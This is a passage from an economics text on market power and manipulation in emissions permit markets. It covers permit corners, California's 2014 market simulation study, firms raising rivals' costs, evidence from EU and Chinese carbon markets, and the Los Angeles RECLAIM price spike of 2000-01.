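A corner exploits a deadline, so it can pay off in days, whereas the large seller in Liski and Montero's model profits over years.

Suppose 110 permits exist and a trader with no emissions owns 20 of them. The other firms own 90 and must surrender 100, so they are 10 short however they trade among themselves. Economists call a trader in this position pivotal. The other firms also can't make up the shortage by cutting emissions, because the emissions have already happened.

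The trader paid €600 for 20 permits, or €30 each. The regulator sells extra permits without limit at a ceiling price of €90, so the trader can charge just under that. It sells 10 permits for about €900. Nobody needs its other 10 this year. If they expire, the trader makes a profit of about €300. If it can bank them and sell them next year for €30 each, it makes about €600 (ignoring interest).

Banking therefore doubles the profit in this example and makes the purchase price easier to explain. If permits expired and everyone knew that 110 existed for 100 units of emissions, the spare permits would be nearly worthless before the trader started buying. Firms would pay €30 only if they feared a shortage. With banking, a permit is worth €30 this year because it will be worth about that much next year.

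The first 10 permits that the trader buys give it no power, because they only absorb the surplus. If permits expire, the trader loses everything it spent on those 10 and needs more than 15 in total to make a profit. Each further permit adds €60 to its profit. If permits can be banked, the trader gets its money back on the first 10 and profits from the eleventh onwards. The number of permits needed to corner a market therefore depends on the size of the surplus, which may be small even in a very large market.

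Corners in ordinary commodities usually work through futures contracts. Pirrong (2009), in *Market Oversight for Cap-and-Trade*, gives the example of a trader who buys futures for 20 million bushels of soybeans when only 5 million are available at the delivery point at the competitive price. The sellers must either bring in soybeans from elsewhere, at growing expense, or pay the trader to release them from their contracts. The trader can charge slightly less for this release than bringing in more soybeans would cost.

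A permit trader could use futures in the same way, by demanding delivery from people who had sold permits they did not own. But permits are entries in a register and cost nothing to transport, so sellers can draw on every unused permit in the system. That makes a permit market harder to corner than a grain market where delivery must be made at a few designated warehouses. Once the spare permits are gone, however, a high price cannot attract more unless the regulator sells them from a reserve or accepts substitutes such as carbon offsets.

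Such schemes were once common. *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong 2017) documents 124 corners and squeezes in American commodity markets between 1867 and 1921. In the cotton corners of 1903 and 1909–10, the price in the United States rose so far that English spinners shipped cotton there from Liverpool, and the cotton went back to England as soon as the corners ended.

In a well-known later squeeze, the investment bank Salomon Brothers and some of its clients bought most of an issue of two-year US Treasury notes in May 1991. Dealers who had promised to deliver those notes, expecting to buy them at or after the auction, had to pay inflated prices. Salomon had also entered false bids in customers' names at other auctions to get around a limit on how much one bidder could buy. In 1992 it paid $290 million to settle the government's case.

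### Why corners fail

The example so far assumes that the trader buys all 20 permits at €30, which is optimistic because large purchases tend to raise the price. If each permit costs €1 more than the last, the twentieth costs €49 and the total is €790. The trader's profit falls from €300 to €110 if permits expire, and from €600 to €410 if it can bank them. If each permit costs €2 more than the last, the total is €980, and the trader loses €80 if permits expire and makes €220 if it can bank them.

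The price will rise even faster if other traders work out what is happening. An owner who expects a permit to fetch €90 in a few weeks has no reason to sell it for €30. If the trader has to pay an average of €45, it makes no profit unless it can bank its leftover permits, and at €60 it makes no profit even then. Firms that are short of permits can also protect themselves by buying early. In Albert Kyle's 1984 model of manipulation in futures markets, a large trader can build up a position cheaply only while others cannot distinguish its orders from ordinary ones.

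Even a successful corner leaves the trader with goods to sell, a problem known in commodity markets as "burying the corpse". In a grain corner, the high price draws extra supplies to the delivery point. The trader has to buy some of them to keep up the pressure on the remaining sellers, then sell them after the price has collapsed.

In the permit example, the trader is left with 10 permits. If it had acted earlier in the year, while firms could still cut emissions, it might have been left with more. Suppose the high price leads firms to cut 3 more units. The trader sells only 7 permits at €90 and keeps 13, and the larger surplus pushes next year's price down to €25. Its profit with banking falls from €600 to €355, and without banking it makes only €30. The trader therefore has good reason to wait until firms have already emitted.

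Pirrong describes how Joseph Leiter's attempt to corner the Chicago wheat market in 1898 and BP's attempt to corner propane in 2004 both failed because the trader misjudged how much extra supply a high price would attract.

A corner also leaves a distinctive pattern in prices. Goods that can be delivered before the deadline become expensive compared with the same goods for later delivery, and then their price collapses. In a permit market, permits valid for the coming deadline would jump in price while those valid only for later deadlines stayed cheap. Comparing the two prices is more reliable than looking for a high price alone, because announcing a tighter cap would usually raise both.

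### What a price ceiling does to the profit

A lower ceiling reduces the maximum price the trader can charge. The table shows the trader's profit at three ceilings. The purchase price either stays at €30 or rises by €1 with each permit the trader buys, and leftover permits are worth €30 each if the trader can bank them.

| Ceiling | Steady price, permits expire | Steady price, permits bankable | Rising price, permits expire | Rising price, permits bankable |
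|---|---|---|---|---|
| €90 | €300 | €600 | €110 | €410 |
| €60 | €0 | €300 | −€190 | €110 |
| €45 | −€150 | €150 | −€340 | −€40 |

A price ceiling close to the normal price removes most of the profit from a corner and can turn it into a loss. It may also deter attempts that would have succeeded, because a trader who might be discovered halfway through has less to gain. It doesn't prevent every corner, though, because a trader who can buy at a steady €30 and bank any leftover permits would make money at any ceiling above €30.

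The ceiling works only if the regulator has enough permits to sell at that price. Suppose its reserve holds only 4. The other firms can buy those at €90, but they are still 6 short, and the trader can charge them whatever they will pay to avoid breaking the law. If paying a fine cancels the obligation, the fine acts as a ceiling, because a firm would rather pay it than buy a permit for more. If the firm has to pay the fine and still obtain the permit later, the price could rise above the fine.

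Extra permits released at a price ceiling loosen the cap unless the regulator takes them out of later years' supply. Polluters might even push the price up to the ceiling on purpose, since the extra permits would lower permit prices in later years.

### The California study of 2014

California opened its carbon market in 2013 with a price floor of about $10 and a reserve of extra permits for sale at $40 to $50. The state asked a group of economists whether anyone could manipulate the market, and Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2014) answered in *Report of the Market Simulation Group on Competitive Supply/Demand Balance*.

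They concluded that the price would probably be either close to the floor or at the reserve. Other state policies, such as quotas for renewable power and fuel-economy standards, would cut emissions whatever permits cost. Beyond those cuts, firms could do little more to cut emissions at prices between the floor and the reserve. Taking a fairly small number of permits off the market might therefore raise the price sharply.

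The market was most vulnerable at the end of the first compliance period. Firms had until November 2015 to surrender permits for their emissions in 2013 and 2014, and they could not use permits dated 2015 or later. Each firm kept its permits in two accounts. It could sell permits from its holding account, which had a fixed limit of about 13 million permits in 2015. It could only surrender the permits in its compliance account, most of which did not count towards the limit.

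On 1 January 2015, the market expanded to cover motor fuels and most natural gas. Large fuel suppliers could then put many more permits into their compliance accounts, including old ones that other firms still needed for 2013–14. Borenstein and colleagues calculated that the six largest companies could each own between 37 and 59 million more 2013–14 permits than they needed for that period, out of a total of only about 330 million.

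Such a company could have bought old permits near the floor price and locked, say, 30 million of them in its compliance account. When the rest of the market discovered the shortage, the company could have sold the permits in its holding account at the reserve price. If it had bought 13 million permits at $12 each and sold them at $50, it would have made about $500 million. Locking up the other permits would have cost it almost nothing, because it would need them later anyway and the floor price was due to rise by 5% a year plus inflation.

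California had banned sales from compliance accounts partly to discourage this kind of withholding, but the ban could have had the opposite effect. A firm that helps create a shortage is usually tempted to sell more as the price rises, and others may expect it to. If its permits are locked in a compliance account, it cannot sell them, which makes the shortage more credible. The ban could also have caused a shortage by accident, if many cautious firms had locked away permits that others turned out to need.

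The study ran 1,000 simulations of the state's future emissions to see how often withholding would push the price up to the reserve. These are its results for the end of the first period, under two assumptions about how easily firms could reduce their need for permits:

| Permits withheld | Medium abatement | Low abatement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 4% |
| 30 million | 7% | 13% |
| 55 million | 19% | 41% |

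For the end of the second period, in 2017, withholding could raise the probability from around 15% to 30% or more. These figures show how often a scheme would work if someone tried it, but don't measure how likely anyone was to try. Withholding would make no difference if emissions were low, because even removing 30 million permits would leave enough for everyone, or if emissions were very high, because the price would reach the reserve anyway.

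The results also favor the manipulator, because the study assumed that the company could buy in secret at the floor price and knew the market's total emissions. A real company would have had to guess those emissions, since the first official figures were due only in November 2014 and covered only 2013. But the study considered only a company acting alone, and two or three of the largest could together have withheld nearly 100 million permits.

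Two companies could push up the price without an explicit agreement. Suppose the market has 60 million spare permits and each company can withhold 40 million. If one reveals that it has locked away 31 million, the other can raise the price to the reserve by withholding the remaining 29 million.

Other permit buyers would have borne most of the cost. Drivers would hardly have noticed, because fuel suppliers would already have been basing their prices on the cost of 2015 permits when the price of old permits jumped. Borenstein and colleagues still thought a sudden transfer of wealth between companies could damage political support for the market.

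One of their three main remedies was a price ceiling backed by an unlimited supply of permits. California's reserve was limited. The regulator had agreed to bring permits forward from later years at the highest reserve price, but this would not help if there were too few for the whole period to 2020. The economists wanted the regulator to sell as many as necessary at that price, using permits from after 2020 or buying equivalents from other carbon markets. They doubted that politicians would let the price rise without limit, and thought it better to settle the response in advance.

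Another was to let firms convert newer permits into older ones for a fee. If 2015 permits cost $12 and the fee were $5, the most anyone would pay for a 2014 permit would fall from $50 to $17. This would bring the ceiling for old permits close to their normal price, as in the last row of the earlier table, without changing the price of new ones. It would also help firms that had bought the wrong permits.

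The economists' third remedy was better information. They wanted more frequent emissions data and, if individual holdings had to stay secret, at least a published measure of how concentrated they were. They argued that confidential monitoring was not enough, because the regulator might see a company building up a huge position within the limits and have no power to stop it. If other firms knew about the position, they could buy the permits they needed before the price rose.

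They also proposed tighter rules on how many old permits a company could put in its compliance account. This would have cut the number of permits one company could withhold at the end of the first period from 30–50 million to around 10 million.

California wrote the first remedy into law in July 2017, when it extended the market to 2030 and required a hard price ceiling. According to *Expecting the Unexpected*, by Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues, the law left the ceiling's level and operation to be decided later.

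In the market's first five years, the price stayed at or very close to the floor. *Expecting the Unexpected* estimates, from information available before trading began, a 95% chance that the price would be at the floor over the whole period from 2013 to 2020. With so many spare permits, a trader would have had to buy a great many before anyone else ran short. The lower caps proposed for the years to 2030 made high prices considerably more likely and left a smaller surplus for a trader to buy up.

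## Can permits be used to gain power in another market?

In the examples so far, traders have profited from the permits themselves, by selling them at a high price or buying them at a low one. A firm could also lose money on permits and make it back by charging more for its own product. Refusing to sell permits to B cost A €12.50 in the earlier example, but A might recover that loss this way.

### Raising rivals' costs

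*Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) extended Hahn's model to a large firm that competes with the small ones for customers as well as permits. The large firm takes permits off the market, which raises their price and therefore its rivals' costs. The rivals then produce less, and the large firm can sell its own product at a higher price.

Suppose A and the small firms all make cement. Each tonne needs one permit and costs €80 to make, not counting the permit. A has received 60 free permits and the small firms 40, so together they make 100 tonnes. Cement then sells for €100 a tonne, so a permit is worth €20. Each one-tonne cut in their combined output raises the price of cement by €1.

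A now buys 10 permits from the small firms and leaves them unused. Output falls to 90 tonnes, the price of cement rises to €110 a tonne and a permit becomes worth €30. Even if the small firms anticipate this and charge A €30 per permit, A spends €300 on permits and earns €600 more on its 60 tonnes of cement.

The plan depends on rivals needing permits. If the small firms could capture their emissions for €25 a tonne, they would do that rather than pay more than €25 for a permit. The price of cement would then rise only to €105, and A's gain would shrink from €300 to €50.

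Customers must also be unable to buy elsewhere. If foreign producers outside the cap could deliver any amount of cement at €103, A would earn only €180 more on its cement and pay €230 for the permits, so it would lose €50. The scheme therefore suits products that are hard to bring in from outside the capped area, such as electricity in a region with few power lines to its neighbours.

A must also be able to move the permit price. This is easier in a small market than in one where power stations, steelworks and refineries all use the same permits and would sell some of theirs as the price rose.

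Finally, permits must be a large enough part of rivals' costs to affect how much they produce. *Do Oligopolists Pollute Less?* (Mansur 2007) gives figures for power plants in the eastern United States in 1999. Sulphur permits added only about $3 per megawatt-hour to the running costs of a typical coal unit in the programme. Permits for nitrogen oxides, which cost $5,244 a ton when that market opened in May, raised some coal plants' running costs by 50% compared with the previous summer.

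Giving rivals free permits does not prevent the scheme, because a firm that uses a permit gives up the chance to sell it. But it does shift the loss from the rivals to their customers. In the cement example, the small firms' income from cement and permit sales, after production costs, rises from €800 to €1,200. They make less cement, but their permits are worth more, so they have little reason to complain.

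Krattenmaker and Salop proposed a general test for this kind of conduct. They would ask whether it unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs and, if so, whether that gives the firm the power to raise prices. If cheap imports were available, A would not have that power even if its competitors' costs rose.

Raising rivals' costs can be more attractive than driving them out by selling below cost, because the firm doesn't have to take losses first. If the large firm sells permits, the strategy gives it another reason to hold them back. If it buys them, the strategy counteracts Hahn's effect, in which a large buyer buys too few. A weak incentive to hurt rivals could then bring the permit market closer to the efficient outcome, but a strong one could make the firm buy too many. Misiolek and Elder showed that the result could even be more expensive than ordinary regulation without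 trading.

In a market with only two producers, one might buy all the other's permits and become the sole producer. Von der Fehr (1993), in *Tradable Emission Rights and Strategic Interaction*, found that this can often raise the two firms' combined profits if neither can operate profitably without permits, the supply of permits is fixed and their products are close substitutes. The buyer could then pay its rival enough to leave and still earn more than before. An ordinary merger may attract new competitors, but here they would have no permits.

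In one of von der Fehr's numerical examples, the equations imply that if one firm holds all the permits, the firms' combined profits rise by about 42% and consumers' benefit falls by about 29%. He thought the danger was small in most air pollution markets, which have many participants, but greater in local water markets. He also singled out British electricity, where two private companies then produced most of the country's sulphur dioxide.

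### Why permit trades reveal so little

Montero doubts that an investigator could detect this strategy by checking whether a large firm buys more permits, or sells fewer, than expected. In his example, a large firm and a group of small firms have the same costs and make the same product. Making *y* units costs *y*², and cutting emissions by *q* units costs *q*². Each unit of output creates one unit of emissions before any cuts, and there are 2 permits. The product's price is 10 minus total output.

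The table compares a large firm that can influence only the permit price with one that can influence both prices:

| Permits the large firm receives | Power over | Its permit trade | Permit price | Product price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | permits only | none | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | both | none | 2.11 | 6.23 |
| 1.5 | permits only | sells 0.33 | 2.17 | 6.00 |
| 1.5 | both | sells 0.33 | 2.29 | 6.24 |
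| 0.5 | permits only | buys 0.33 | 1.83 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | both | buys 0.33 | 1.94 | 6.22 |

In this example, the large firm's power over the product market raises the product and permit prices but doesn't change the permit trades. The large firm wants to raise its rivals' costs, which pushes it to sell fewer permits. Two other effects push it to sell more. It produces less to raise the product's price, so it needs fewer permits itself. The small firms also use some of the permits they buy to expand production, so selling to them lowers the permit price less than it otherwise would. Together, these two effects exactly offset the first.

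In the cement example, A could similarly use only 50 of its own 60 permits and make 50 tonnes, instead of buying 10 permits. Cement would still cost €110, and A's total profit would still be €1,500. An investigator who looked only at trades would see a scheme only if A bought the permits.

Montero grants that the exact cancellation depends partly on his assumptions. He argues that theory gives no general rule for how such a firm will trade, so a test has to fit the particular industry. Some large buyers in the American sulphur market, for instance, sold electricity in concentrated markets. Montero did not think this was evidence of manipulation, though Misiolek and Elder's argument might make it look suspicious.

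Mansur's study shows how much a firm's power over its product can affect its need for permits. In 1999, regulators let power companies in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland set their own prices in the wholesale market. The two companies with the most to gain from high prices cut their emissions by about 20% relative to other firms and their own past. Mansur attributes about a third of the region's fall in pollution that summer to companies using their market power, and the rest to changes in costs. Such a company could end up with spare permits simply because it had made less electricity. (Mansur assumed that the permit market itself was competitive.)

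The effect on permit prices also depends on whether the firms compete in the same product market. Dickson and MacKenzie (2016), in *Strategic trade in pollution permits*, found that permits become cheaper if each firm has a monopoly in a separate product market, because monopolists produce less. If the firms compete for the same customers, they can push the permit price up by trying to weaken one another.

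Experimenters can set each firm's costs in a laboratory and more easily see what the firm is doing. Brown-Kruse, Elliott and Godby (1995), in *Strategic Manipulation of Pollution Permit Markets*, found that participants playing dominant firms used permits to shut out rivals. This suggests that people can discover the strategy, though real markets may not often meet the conditions it requires.

### Profiting from expensive permits without hurting rivals

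A high permit price can also benefit a firm by raising the price of everything it sells. In many electricity markets, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price that all plants receive. That plant usually burns coal or gas, and its owner adds the cost of permits to the price it asks. Nuclear and hydroelectric plants also earn the higher price, although they need no permits.

Hintermann (2015), in *Market power in emission permit markets*, worked out when a company gains overall. If the permit price rises by €1 and electricity rises by *c* euros per megawatt-hour as a result, the company gains when

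*c* × its output in megawatt-hours > the number of permits it has to buy.

Suppose *c* is 0.7 and a company with both nuclear and coal plants sells 100 megawatt-hours and emits 50 tonnes. If it has to buy all 50 permits, a €1 increase in the permit price costs it €50 but brings in €70 through higher electricity prices. A company that sells the same amount but burns only coal and emits 90 tonnes would lose €20. If it received 30 free permits, it would need to buy only 60 and would gain €10.

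This changes the advice from Hahn's model, in which a dominant firm has no reason to distort the price if it receives exactly the permits it needs. In Hintermann's model, a firm with that many free permits wants a higher price, and it must receive fewer to remove the distortion. The allocation that does this can even be negative, so the firm would want a higher price even if it had to buy every permit. The finding that large buyers have little power to hold prices down is therefore less reassuring, since some of them would rather push prices up.

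Rival power companies also gain from the higher electricity price, so they have no reason to resist. The cost falls on consumers, and on taxpayers if the government gives away permits it could have auctioned.

### Europe's power companies, 2005–07

Hintermann tested his theory on the ten electricity companies with the highest emissions in the first phase of the EU carbon market. Together they generated about half of the EU's electricity. They received 1,683 million free permits and emitted 1,817 million tonnes, so most of them had to buy permits. He combined official records of permit transfers with the companies' business reports, and assumed that a €1 increase in the permit price raised electricity prices by €0.40 to €1.

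All ten companies gained from a higher permit price, even at the low end of that range. The German company RWE, for example, burned a lot of coal and was about 29 million permits short. A €1 increase in the permit price would have cost it about €29 million but brought in about €262 million on its 656 million megawatt-hours.

A company that gains from a high price may still do nothing to raise it. Hintermann therefore looked for companies that at some point held more permits than they needed to cover all their emissions in the three years of the first phase. He counted net sellers only if they also had a surplus at the end. These companies could not have been banking permits for the second phase, because first-phase permits were worthless by then.

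Six of the ten had excess holdings: RWE, E.ON, Vattenfall, EdF, Suez and EnBW. Hintermann then considered two innocent explanations.

One explanation was that the companies were betting on a price rise. If so, he argued, they would have arranged to sell their surplus before the phase ended. But RWE, E.ON and EdF took in more permits than they delivered in the last main delivery months, and the other three sold only part of their surplus. This does not rule out a failed bet, because a company waiting for a higher price would have had little reason to sell its leftover permits once they were almost worthless.

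The other explanation was insurance against unexpectedly high emissions. Hintermann could test this for four companies by forecasting their emissions from past output and other public data. At several dates, RWE and Vattenfall held more permits than they would have needed to cover a level of emissions they had only a 5% chance of exceeding. E.ON and EdF did not, though the forecast for EdF was very imprecise. The companies could presumably predict their own emissions better than he could, which makes insurance a less convincing explanation for RWE and Vattenfall.

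Hintermann concluded that manipulation was a likely explanation for those two companies and a possible one for the other four. He did not claim proof, since he could not observe the companies' reasoning or abatement costs, and he did not estimate how much their holdings raised the permit price. André and de Castro (2015), in *Scarcity Rents and Incentives for Price Manipulation in Emissions Permit Markets*, mention a suggestion that tacit collusion caused the high prices of the first phase. Hintermann's results count against collusion by all ten companies, because four of the ten had no excess holdings.

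The ten companies held about 30 million surplus permits at the end, less than 5% of the 653 million left over in the whole market. That seems too few to explain a price above €20. But many smaller firms with spare permits were slow to start trading. In the 16 countries where Hintermann could match the records, plants that had traded at least once by April 2006 had received only about half of the permits. The large companies may therefore have had more influence in the first year or two, when he thought manipulation was most plausible.

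His test cannot simply be repeated for later years. Firms have been able to bank EU permits since 2008, so a firm that holds more than it needs may just be saving them for later. Power companies also lost most of their free permits in 2013, but those with plenty of nuclear or renewable power could still gain from a high permit price.

### Evidence from China

Zhu, Wang and Zhang, in *Identifying Strategic Traders in China’s Pilot Carbon Emissions Trading Scheme* (2020), looked for market power among 1,867 firms in seven regional carbon markets. They classed a firm as a strategic seller if its marginal abatement cost was below the permit price, and as a strategic buyer if it was above. They found such traders in several regions and industries, and calculated that strategic behaviour sharply reduced trading and raised the cost of compliance. However, they derived each firm's abatement cost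 from a model of the whole economy, assuming that firms with higher emissions per unit of output could cut them more cheaply. The study therefore shows which firms could have gained from acting strategically, but not how those firms actually behaved. It also did not test for effects on product prices.

China's national market, which opened in 2021, is also concentrated. Fewer than ten of the more than 2,200 companies taking part held most of the spare permits, according to Carbon Pulse's *China ETS market power in the hands of the few, analysts find* (2022). Five large state-owned groups dominate electricity generation. These conditions seem to favor using permits to influence electricity prices.

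Permit prices seem to have had little effect on electricity prices in three Chinese provinces. In *Carbon Markets with Chinese Characteristics*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied wholesale prices in Shandong, Shanxi and Guangdong from 2021 to 2023. They found that fuel costs passed through to electricity prices almost one for one, while carbon costs had no statistically significant effect. But the carbon estimates were imprecise, and the researchers classed the hourly estimate for Guangdong as insignificant although it was positive and more than three times its standard error.

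The reason is how China hands out permits. Each plant receives a set number per unit of electricity, called the benchmark, so it has to buy permits only if it emits more than that and can sell the surplus if it emits less. The benchmarks were so generous that the plant setting the electricity price received a subsidy in 90% of cases. A higher permit price would have increased that subsidy, so the plant would have had no reason to charge more for electricity. Hintermann's *c* would then be about zero or negative, and a power company that had to buy permits would only lose money by raising their price.

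Large companies may have gained an advantage through the benchmarks instead. In 2024 the rules penalised 92 generating units owned by the five groups and 431 owned by other companies. In the regional markets, officials also tightened benchmarks more slowly in industries with more state ownership. He and colleagues consider this consistent with regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they regulate. But inefficient plants would do worse under any benchmark, so the difference in penalties alone does not show that the groups influenced the rules.

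## What happened to Los Angeles permit prices in 2000–01?

Hintermann showed that European power companies gained from expensive permits, but he could not see how they bid for permits or how the permits affected their electricity bids. The records from Los Angeles are better. In 2000 the price of a permit to emit nitrogen oxides there rose about tenfold while California's electricity market was breaking down. Some of the power companies buying permits stood to gain from the rise. But the region was also running out of permits, so the price would have risen even if every buyer had wanted it low.

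### How RECLAIM worked

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) began in 1994 under the South Coast Air Quality Management District (South Coast AQMD), which is responsible for air quality in and around Los Angeles. The programme limited emissions of sulphur oxides and of nitrogen oxides, which come from burning fuel and help form smog. It covered refineries, power plants, cement works and other sites that emitted at least four tons of either pollutant a year, but exempted services such as landfills and fire stations. It had 364 members by January 2001, according to *Report on Potential Backstop Measures to Stabilize NOx RECLAIM Trading Credits Prices* (2001), a study of the price spike by South Coast AQMD staff.

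Members received their permits for free. Each permit, called a RECLAIM Trading Credit (RTC), allowed its holder to emit one pound of a pollutant in a specified year. The number of permits issued each year fell until 2003. Power plants had the deepest cuts, and their allocation for nitrogen oxides shrank by 81%.

The regulator designed the programme while California was in recession, so it based allocations on firms' production in better years. This created a large surplus of permits. In 1994 members received permits for about 41,400 tons of nitrogen oxides but emitted about 25,300 tons.

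Nobody could bank the surplus. To keep all the permits from expiring on the same day, the regulator randomly divided members into two groups, one with a compliance year of January to December and the other July to June. Either group could use both kinds of permit, so a refinery could cover its March 2000 emissions with a permit for calendar year 2000 or one that ran from July 1999 to June 2000. This helped firms shift permits by a few months, but they could not carry the 1994 surplus into 2000.

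Firms traded privately or through brokers, and each buyer and seller agreed on their own price, so two buyers could pay very different amounts for the same kind of permit. The records also often left it unclear who was selling. Among permits sold in 2000, they listed brokers as the sellers of 61% of those that expired that June and 65% of those that expired in December. The regulator's staff later asked for a rule requiring brokers to name the real seller.

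Permits for 1994 to 1997 cost less than $500 a ton. At that price, many firms bought permits instead of pollution controls. Meanwhile, the regulator kept cutting allocations, which by 1999 had fallen to about the level of emissions.

### The price spike

California opened its wholesale electricity market in April 1998. As part of the reform, the state's three large private utilities sold most of their gas-fired power plants to five out-of-state companies. Wholesale prices stayed near forecasts for two years, then began to climb in May 2000. *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market* (Joskow and Kahn, 2001) reports that prices that summer were four to five times as high as in 1998 and 1999.

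Permit prices rose sharply in June 2000. Kolstad and Wolak (2003), in *Using Environmental Emissions Permit Prices to Raise Electricity Prices*, calculate that permits for the year 2000 averaged $2.25 a pound in trades made in 1999, $21.11 in 2000 and $23.19 in 2001. South Coast AQMD gives $4,284 a ton for 1999 and more than $45,000 for the first ten months of 2000, although the letter introducing its report gives about $39,000. By all these figures, prices rose to between nine and eleven times their 1999 level.

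Members spent $177 million on nitrogen oxide permits in 2000, out of the $253 million they had spent since the programme began. Power plants had received about 14% of that year's permits, but they bought 60% of the permits that expired in June and 67% of those that expired in December. The price of sulphur permits, which power plants did not need, stayed between about $1,500 and $3,000 a ton.

That contrast makes it fairly clear that power companies' buying drove up the price, but not whether they bought permits because they needed them or because a high price would benefit them.

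### Why a power company might want expensive permits

Some plants in the district emitted 0.1 pounds of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour of electricity, and others emitted more than 5 pounds. At $21.11 a pound, permits cost a plant emitting 5 pounds $105.55 per megawatt-hour and a plant emitting 0.1 pounds $2.11. But in any hour the electricity market paid all plants the same price, usually across the whole state. If the dirtier plant set that price and its owner added the full cost of permits to its bid, the cleaner plant would collect an extra $105.55 per megawatt-hour and keep about $103 after paying for its own permits. A plant outside the district would keep the full $105.55 because it needed no permits.

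As in Hintermann's model, a company could therefore gain from a higher permit price even if it had to buy every permit it used, provided most of its electricity came from cleaner plants or from outside the district.

This would not work in a competitive market, because other suppliers would undercut the dirty plant. But in the summer of 2000, California often had too few of them. Kolstad and Wolak cite estimates that average electricity imports had fallen to about half their level of the previous two years.

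They also suggest a second motive, which was to justify high electricity prices. Federal law required wholesale prices to be "just and reasonable", so a company that charged a great deal might later have to defend its prices, and a receipt for expensive permits would help. Since each permit trade had its own price, a company could pay a high price for a few permits and cite it to defend its bids, without making permits more expensive for anyone else.

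Montero notes that this strategy requires a thinly traded permit market in which price differences persist, and a regulator who might question electricity bids, a combination he considers very specific to California. Unlike raising rivals' costs, it does not require the company to have a large share of the permits.

Some features of the permit market fit this account. Prices for the same permit varied much more in 2000, and the average trade shrank from 134,000 pounds in 1998 to 11,900 in 2001, as one would expect if some buyers wanted only a few permits at a high price. But trades also shrink when sellers have little left to sell, and the $111.7 million that power plants spent on permits in 2000 seems like a lot if they only wanted a record of high prices.

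### What power companies paid

Power plants paid an average of about $12.50 a pound for the permits they bought in 2000, and refineries paid about $6.30. These averages combine permits for different years, some cheap and some expensive, so they are a poor guide to which buyers paid more than the going price.

Kolstad and Wolak made a fairer comparison using 1,792 trades of permits for the years 1997 to 2001. They estimated how much the price depended on the type of buyer after allowing for the year of the permit, and then repeated the calculation allowing for the calendar year of the trade as well. Power companies had paid about the same as other buyers for permits for 1997 to 1999. But companies with plants both inside and outside the district paid 21–27% more for year-2000 permits and 25–30% more for year-2001 permits. (These are differences in logarithms. In ordinary percentages they come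 to about 23–31% and 28–35%.)

The companies in this group, Dynegy and Reliant, had good reason to want high electricity prices because their plants outside the district needed no permits. Companies with plants only inside the district also seemed to pay more, but those estimates were less precise.

The timing of purchases may explain part of the difference. Permit prices climbed steeply during 2000, and the calculation accounted only for the year of a trade, not the month. A company that bought in October would appear to have overpaid compared with one that bought in February, even if both paid the going rate. Power companies had to run their plants hard from the summer onwards, so they may well have bought late in the year.

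Montero suggests that power companies may also have bargained poorly, since a company that could immediately sell electricity at a very high price had little time to haggle over permits. He doubts that overpaying would have made a good excuse, because a regulator could ask why a company always paid more than other buyers.

### How power plants ran

If companies treated permits as a real cost, they should have run their plants in the district less when permits were expensive. To test this, Kolstad and Wolak compared the hourly output of 92 generating units from June 1998 to December 2000 with a simulation by Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak. The simulation assumed that no company could influence the electricity price and that every company counted permits as a full cost. It allowed for breakdowns by drawing 100 random combinations of available units for each hour.

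The table shows how much the units' output rose relative to the simulation, compared with 1998 and with the change at other companies' units. The figures are in megawatt-hours per hour.

| Location and owner of the unit | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| In the district; owner has plants only there | 19 | 56 |
| In the district; owner also has plants elsewhere | 35 | 67 |
| Outside the district; owner has plants in both areas | 24 | 47 |

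Kolstad and Wolak argue that companies held back cheap plants and ran ones with high permit costs so that the high-cost plants would set the electricity price more often. But output also rose by 47 megawatt-hours at units outside the district, which needed no permits, so something other than permits must explain much of the increase.

Units with higher permit costs ran more relative to the simulation, but the effect was small. Kolstad and Wolak estimate that in 2000, a permit cost of $105 per megawatt-hour was associated with only about 4 to 6 extra megawatt-hours of output per hour.

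A dirty plant may also keep running because the grid operator needs it. Power lines can carry only so much electricity into a city, so some local plants have to run whatever they cost. As permit prices rose, the simulation would have used such a plant less while the real one kept running, and the gap between them would have grown without any manipulation. Kolstad and Wolak acknowledged this problem and left it for future work.

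### How power companies bid

The most direct evidence comes from the companies' bids in the market that balanced supply and demand at short notice. A company with market power bids above its cost, and the best markup depends on how many sales it would lose by charging more. Kolstad and Wolak calculated those losses from the bids of everyone else in the market. They could then work backwards from the electricity price to the cost at which the company's bid would have made the most profit:

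implied cost = price × (1 − 1/*e*),

where *e* is the percentage of its sales that the company would lose if the price rose by 1%. If electricity sold for $100 and a 1% increase would have lost the company 4% of its sales, its implied cost was $75.

They did this for the five large companies in the summers of 1998, 1999 and 2000, which gave 14,256 observations. A company's implied cost rose by 96 cents when fuel for the most expensive unit it was running cost $1 more per megawatt-hour, but by only 45 cents when permits for that unit cost $1 more. For the three companies with plants in the district, the separate permit figures ranged from 16 to 63 cents.

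This suggests that the companies treated fuel as a full cost but permits as only a partial one. As Montero himself points out, this also counts against his explanation, because a company that had been forced to pay high prices for permits should have passed on the whole cost in its bids.

However, the method assumes that companies chose the most profitable bid every hour. The separate fuel figures ranged from 74 cents to $1.26. Kolstad and Wolak report that these did not differ significantly from $1 when tested together, but their margins of error suggest that some did individually. They also had to use a single average permit price for each month, although buyers were paying very different amounts. Measuring a cost imprecisely usually makes its effect look smaller than it is, so the companies may have counted more of the permit cost than the 45 cents implies.

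The answer affects how much of California's electricity crisis to blame on market power. In research commissioned by the utility Southern California Edison, Joskow and Kahn simulated a competitive electricity market for the summer of 2000. Expensive gas, high demand and low imports explained part of the rise in electricity prices, and the full cost of permits explained more, especially towards the end of the summer. For most of the summer, there was still a large gap between actual and simulated prices, which they attributed to market power and related flaws in the market. If generators used permit costs partly as an excuse for high bids, the true gap was larger.

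### The case for an ordinary shortage

RECLAIM's members emitted about 20,900 tons of nitrogen oxides in 1999, but permits for 2000 covered only about 17,000 tons. They would have been about 3,900 tons short even if they had burned no more fuel than the year before.

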